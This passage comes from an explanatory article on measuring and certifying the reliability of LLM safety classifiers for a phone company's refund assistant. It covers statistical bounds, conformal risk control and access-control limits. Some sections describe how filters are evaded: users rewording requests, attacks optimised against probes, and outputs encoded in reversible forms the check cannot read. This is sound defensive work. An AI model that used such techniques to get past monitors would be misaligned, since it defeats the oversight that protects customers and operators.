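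If the test does find leaks, the company can use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which Jawad and colleagues use for missed attacks. It applies the same reasoning to any number of leaks, giving the highest true leak rate at which the test would still have at least a 5% chance of finding so few.

| Leaks found in 3,000 requests | 95% upper bound | Leaks a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 100 |
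| 1 | 0.16% | 158 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 258 |
| 6 | 0.39% | 394 |

At its actual leak rate of 0.2%, the phone company should expect six leaks in such a test and would see none in only about one of every 400 tests. Small tests provide much less evidence. Arize's 13 messages include three attacks, and blocking all three is consistent with a miss rate of up to 63%.

A test on ordinary requests also reveals little about the classifier. If 2% of drafts are unacceptable, 3,000 requests produce about 60 unacceptable drafts, and blocking all 60 only shows that the classifier's miss rate is probably below 4.9%. The company could instead give the classifier 3,000 unacceptable drafts. If it blocked them all, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 0.1%, and the expected number of leaks would be at most 2% × 0.1% × 100,000 = 2 a day. As with benchmark miss rates, this holds only if the test drafts resemble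 the generator's real failures.

The bound also assumes that the company chose its configuration before looking at the results. If it tries 20 versions of the policy on the same requests and keeps the best one, that version may have scored best by luck. Jawad and colleagues correct for this by dividing the permitted chance of error by the number of versions. For 20 versions, 5% becomes 0.25%, and the upper bound after a test with no failures doubles to 0.2%. If an engineer reads the failures, edits the policy to fix them and reruns the same requests, the bound no longer applies, because the new policy was fitted to those requests. The company should keep a fresh set of requests for the final test.

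### Ten prompts run 300 times

Ten prompts run 300 times each also make 3,000 runs, but they provide much weaker evidence than 3,000 different prompts. If 1% of customers' questions always produced a leak and the rest never did, the phone company would have 1,000 leaks a day. Yet ten randomly chosen questions would all be harmless 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), and then all 3,000 runs would be clean. With 3,000 different questions, the chance of a clean result would be practically zero.

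Survey statisticians have a standard approximation for this problem. With N runs in total, m runs of each prompt, and a correlation ρ between the results of two runs of the same prompt:

effective number of runs = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The table applies the formula to a clean test with ten prompts. The upper bounds are rough because the formula is designed for averages, not counts of zero.

| Correlation between runs of a prompt | Effective number of runs | 95% upper bound |
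|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.01 | 752 | 0.40% |
| 0.1 | 97 | 3% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 quadruples the bound. The real correlation may be much larger, because some false promises get past the classifier every time.

The 300 runs still help estimate how often a particular prompt leaks data. If a request for another customer's address never leaks it in 300 runs, the leak rate for that request is probably below 1%. The company could therefore run thousands of different requests once each to estimate the overall rate, and repeat a few dangerous ones many times to estimate theirs.

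Different prompts can also be too similar. A set of 3,000 requests written by one engineer leaves out whatever that engineer didn't think of, and 50 rewordings of one question provide closer to one test than 50. Requests sent in a single afternoon may miss problems that appear when the servers are busy.

### Choosing a threshold with a known error limit

The tests so far measure a threshold that the company has already chosen. Conformal risk control works in the other direction: the company states the error rate it will accept, and the method selects a threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give the general rule:

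choose the least strict setting λ for which n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of labelled examples in the calibration set, R(λ) is the average loss on them at setting λ, B is the largest possible loss on one example, and α is the limit. For the phone company, the examples can be unacceptable drafts, with a loss of 1 if the classifier passes a draft and 0 if it blocks it. The rule then becomes:

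(missed drafts + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 unacceptable drafts and a limit of 5%, the company may miss at most 49, since (49 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 5%. The company starts with a threshold so strict that the classifier blocks everything, then loosens it until one more step would let a 50th unacceptable draft through. The expected miss rate on the next unacceptable draft is then at most 5%.

The extra 1 in the formula counts that next draft as one the classifier misses. If the new draft comes from the same source as the other 999, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. Its expected loss is therefore the average over all 1,000, and the rule keeps that average within the limit even in that worst case. The method doesn't require the classifier's scores to be accurate probabilities, but a poor classifier will need a stricter threshold and block more good answers.

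Collecting the calibration set takes the most work. When 2% of drafts are unacceptable, staff have to read about 50,000 random drafts to find 999 unacceptable ones. A stricter limit needs more examples. With a limit of 0.1%, a set of 999 allows no misses, and a smaller set can support that limit only if the threshold blocks everything.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the company might have drawn. With 999 drafts and a limit of 5%, the chosen threshold's true miss rate will be above 5% almost half the time, though rarely above 6.5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues found a similar spread in a test on medical images, with a limit of 10% and 1,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the error averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. A company that wants confidence in its own threshold can use an upper bound like the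 one in the previous section.

### Retries can undo the guarantee

The rule works only if a stricter setting never increases the loss on any example. A single classifier call meets this condition because lowering the blocking threshold never lets through a draft that was previously blocked. An application that regenerates after a block may not meet it. Suppose the first draft is acceptable and scores 0.3, and the second is a false promise that scores 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the customer gets the acceptable draft, but at a stricter threshold of 0.25, the classifier blocks that draft and passes the false promise.

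Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the company sets. They fix this by replacing each example's loss at a given setting with its highest loss at that setting or any stricter one. A follow-up, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), compares this with a less cautious method that corrects only the average loss, and notes that the less cautious method has a guarantee only as the number of examples grows without limit. To use the more cautious method, the phone company would have to save every draft its retries could produce for each calibration request, then work out what the customer would receive at every threshold.

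### Conformal methods applied to guardrails

A conformal guarantee covers only the error that the operator chooses to limit, so a vendor's claim of "guaranteed error control" is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which error it covers. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to classifiers that screen emails, and limits false alarms. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, false alarms fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the share of harmful emails that it missed rose from 6.2% to 12.5%. If the phone company's classifier had the same error rates, false alarms would fall from 3,920 to 784 a day, but leaks would rise from 124 to 250.

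The scores of general models can also be too coarse for fine threshold adjustments. Bista and colleagues got only 10 or 11 different scores from such models, so many thresholds had the same effect. Jawad and colleagues point out that some hosted models don't provide token probabilities at all, and they adjust the classifier's written policy instead of a threshold.

One of the two methods generates 20 versions of the policy and tests each on labelled examples not used to write them. It keeps the versions whose upper bound on the share of missed attacks is below a set limit, then chooses the one that passes the most harmless texts. In a test on instructions hidden in documents, with GPT-4o-mini as the classifier, the original policy missed 60% of attacks. With a limit of 10%, the selected policy missed 6% of new attacks and passed 84% of harmless texts. With GPT-5.4-mini, none of the 20 versions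 met a limit of 10% or even 20%.

The other method repeatedly rewrites the policy in response to its results on held-out examples, and restricts how much each result reveals about them. It found a qualifying policy in all 12 prompt-attack settings, but one of these policies, at the 10% limit, passed only 58% of harmless texts. Jawad and colleagues also repeated the process on 50 random data splits at each of two limits. It returned a policy in 99 of the 100 runs, and all 99 stayed within the limit on new examples, although the guarantee was only that this would happen 90% of the time.

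These are the most direct applications to guardrails, but their limits of 10% to 30% are loose. A certified miss rate of 10% would still allow the phone company's 200 leaks a day. The certificate also requires a classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same text, which temperature 0 alone doesn't ensure.

### When future requests are different

All these bounds assume that future requests resemble the calibration set. More precisely, the old and new examples must be exchangeable, meaning that if someone shuffled them together, their order wouldn't reveal which were new. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of several safeguards so that each blocked 1% of 805 ordinary instructions, but the rate differed on other collections of harmless requests.

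Ordinary business changes can break the assumption. Suppose the phone company launches a new tariff, 3% of its unacceptable drafts now make false claims about the tariff, and the classifier misses all of these. If the classifier still misses 5% of the older kinds of violation, its overall miss rate rises to 0.97 × 5% + 3% = 7.85%. If the company can measure how its mix of topics has changed, it can give more weight to calibration examples from topics that have become more common. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this restores the guarantee if the weights are correct and the same text would still get the same label. Reweighting can't help with the new tariff if the calibration set has no examples of it.

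They also give a bound for changes of any kind, which adds up the differences between each calibration example and the next request. With 999 examples that each differ from the new request's distribution by only 0.1%, the sum adds almost 100 percentage points to the limit, so the bound no longer guarantees anything useful.

Users who adapt to the check create a harder problem. A customer who gets a refusal may reword the question until an answer comes through, so later requests contain more of the wordings that the classifier misses. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a probe separated ordinary harmful and harmless requests well, with a score of 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it blocked none of the requests that an attacker had optimised against it, because the probe's scores for them had moved into the range for harmless requests.

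Jawad and colleagues tested their selected policies against an attacker who could try many altered versions of the same text. With 100 tries, a policy from an ordinary optimisation method let at least one version through for about 80% of the texts. Their strictest policy did so for at most 7%. This is encouraging, but the test used only 30 texts, and two successful attacks out of 30 are consistent with a true rate of up to about 20%. The strictest policy also passed only 58% of harmless texts. The paper describes the result as a diagnostic and says that the certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts.

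A company can include known alterations in its calibration by counting an example as missed if any altered version passes. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee then holds for those alterations. It doesn't cover alterations users invent later.

### Trying to prove that a classifier has no gaps

A guarantee that covers inventive users would have to apply to every possible input. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that testing with attacks can rule out only the attacks tried. They tried to prove a stronger guarantee for three classifiers they had trained to detect toxic text.

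A classifier turns each text into a long list of numbers, then computes a score from a weighted sum of them. Kezins and colleagues drew a box around the numbers for 10,000 harmful examples and calculated the lowest score anywhere inside it. If that score were above the threshold, the classifier would provably block everything in the box. All three classifiers failed this test, even when the team used several smaller boxes.

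A failure doesn't prove that a real text can get through, because the box also contains combinations of numbers that perhaps no text produces, and the method can't turn a failing point back into words. A success would not have covered all harmful text either. For the largest model, a single box built from 9,900 examples contained only 23 of 100 new harmful ones. The method is therefore more useful for comparing classifiers than for making promises to customers.

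### What theory says about filters

Two theoretical papers argue that some filters can't work in every case, however good the classifier is. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a check that reads only the generator's output and tries to judge its meaning. The paper assumes that the generator can rewrite its output in any reversible form a user requests, that the user may know how to reverse it while the check doesn't, and that the rewritten text is unacceptable whenever the original is. Under these assumptions, any output could be a disguised version of an unacceptable one, so a check that must never let one through has to block everything.

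The paper argues that a perfect check on generated code is impossible in theory, because no general procedure can determine from a program's code what the program will do. The proof doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. The paper also argues that a user can collect acceptable pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something unacceptable, although the user has to know how the pieces fit together.

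These results matter little for the phone company's most common leaks. A false promise of a discount has to be readable to mislead a customer, and ordinary customers don't ask for their bills in a secret code. The results matter more if the generator can read other people's records, because a user might get it to disclose them in a form that the classifier doesn't recognise. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes when they transform text, and that the strict result doesn't apply to a check that reads both the request and the answer.

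*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that have less computing power than the model they protect. This is a realistic assumption for a small guard model that checks a large generator's inputs. The proof also assumes that the filter can't see inside the model and that there are cryptographic puzzles nobody can solve faster than a set time. Under these assumptions, there are some models for which a user can write harmful prompts that no sufficiently fast filter can distinguish from innocent ones, because only the model has enough time to uncover the hidden request.

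Ball and colleagues prove a limit on output checks that holds even when the filter has more computing power than the generator. For any model, there is another model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's harmless ones. The proof requires a kind of harm that is hard to recognise from the answer. Ball and colleagues agree that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to judge. A price that isn't on the price list is easy to judge. Their own example of a hard case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain customers.

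Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't make AI systems safe, but their theorems prove only that filters fail for some specially constructed models. They concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real losses before. In 2016, an attacker stole over $60 million by exploiting a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. The flaw had once seemed like a theoretical curiosity.

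A filter can still be useful despite a worst-case result, because the result doesn't measure how often the worst case occurs. The phone company's classifier still blocks 1,800 of 2,000 unacceptable drafts a day. Glukhov and colleagues make a similar point about computer security, where engineers routinely reduce the risk from problems they can't fully solve by controlling access and monitoring users. But the company can't claim that no request can get past its classifier.

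### What ordinary code can enforce exactly

Some guarantees don't depend on judging what text means. The application can enforce these regardless of the generator's output or the classifier's result, provided the code is correct and no other path bypasses it.

The strictest option is to limit output to approved texts. Glukhov and colleagues note that this excludes unexpected outputs but makes the model less useful. The phone company could have staff write 200 answers and let the generator return only the number of one of them. Customers would then read only what staff had approved, though they could still get the wrong answer, such as the cancellation terms for another tariff. The choice of answer can also reveal information. Glukhov and colleagues show that, in principle, a user could extract a secret piece by piece from a model that can return only two different texts. The company should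 therefore keep secrets away from the generator even if its answers come from a list.

The application can require tool calls to match a schema with a fixed list of fields and permitted values. For example, a refund proposal must contain one order number and one positive amount in euros, and the code rejects anything else. This prevents a sentence such as "refund whatever seems fair" from reaching the payment system, but a valid proposal can still name the wrong order.

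The refund limits described earlier cap the damage from a valid but wrong proposal. Suppose the payment system allows €50 per refund, €100 per account in a month and €25,000 in total in a day. It has to check and update each total in a single step. Otherwise, if an account has €50 left in its monthly allowance, two €40 refunds that arrive together could both pass the check before either is counted.

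The application should also enforce permissions outside the model. When a customer logs in, the application itself can attach her identity to every database request. If the generator requests another customer's order, the database rejects the request, however convincing the conversation was, so the generator never receives the address it might have revealed. Glukhov and colleagues recommend this kind of access control because it limits what untrusted inputs can do without having to judge what they mean.

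The company should test these rules as well, by having a test program propose a refund of €51, another customer's order, and two refunds at the same moment. One success is enough to show that the rule isn't enforced. For the refund assistant, the company could then separate its claims like this:

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds €50, and no account gets more than €100 a month | Enforced | The payment system refuses anything above the limits |
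| Customers can get refunds only on their own orders | Enforced | The application takes the identity from the login |
| No refund starts without a "pass" from the tool check | Enforced | The payment code requires a stored verdict that matches the proposal |
| Fewer than 1% of paid refunds are wrong | Estimated | Staff reviewed 300 random refunds and found no errors |
| The classifier blocks about 5% of refunds that customers are owed | Estimated | Staff reviewed a random sample of proposals |
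| The error rate will be the same after a new tariff | Unknown | The company has no sample from the new traffic yet |
| A customer who studies the checks can't get an undeserved refund | Unknown | No test covers every method that someone might invent |

At 500 refunds a day, an error rate of 1% means up to five wrong refunds. Each is capped at €50, so the expected loss is at most €250 a day. If somebody finds a reliable way past the classifier, that estimate no longer applies, but the limits still cap the loss at €100 a month per account and €25,000 a day across all accounts. The company can lower the daily maximum by requiring staff to approve every refund after the first €10,000 each day.
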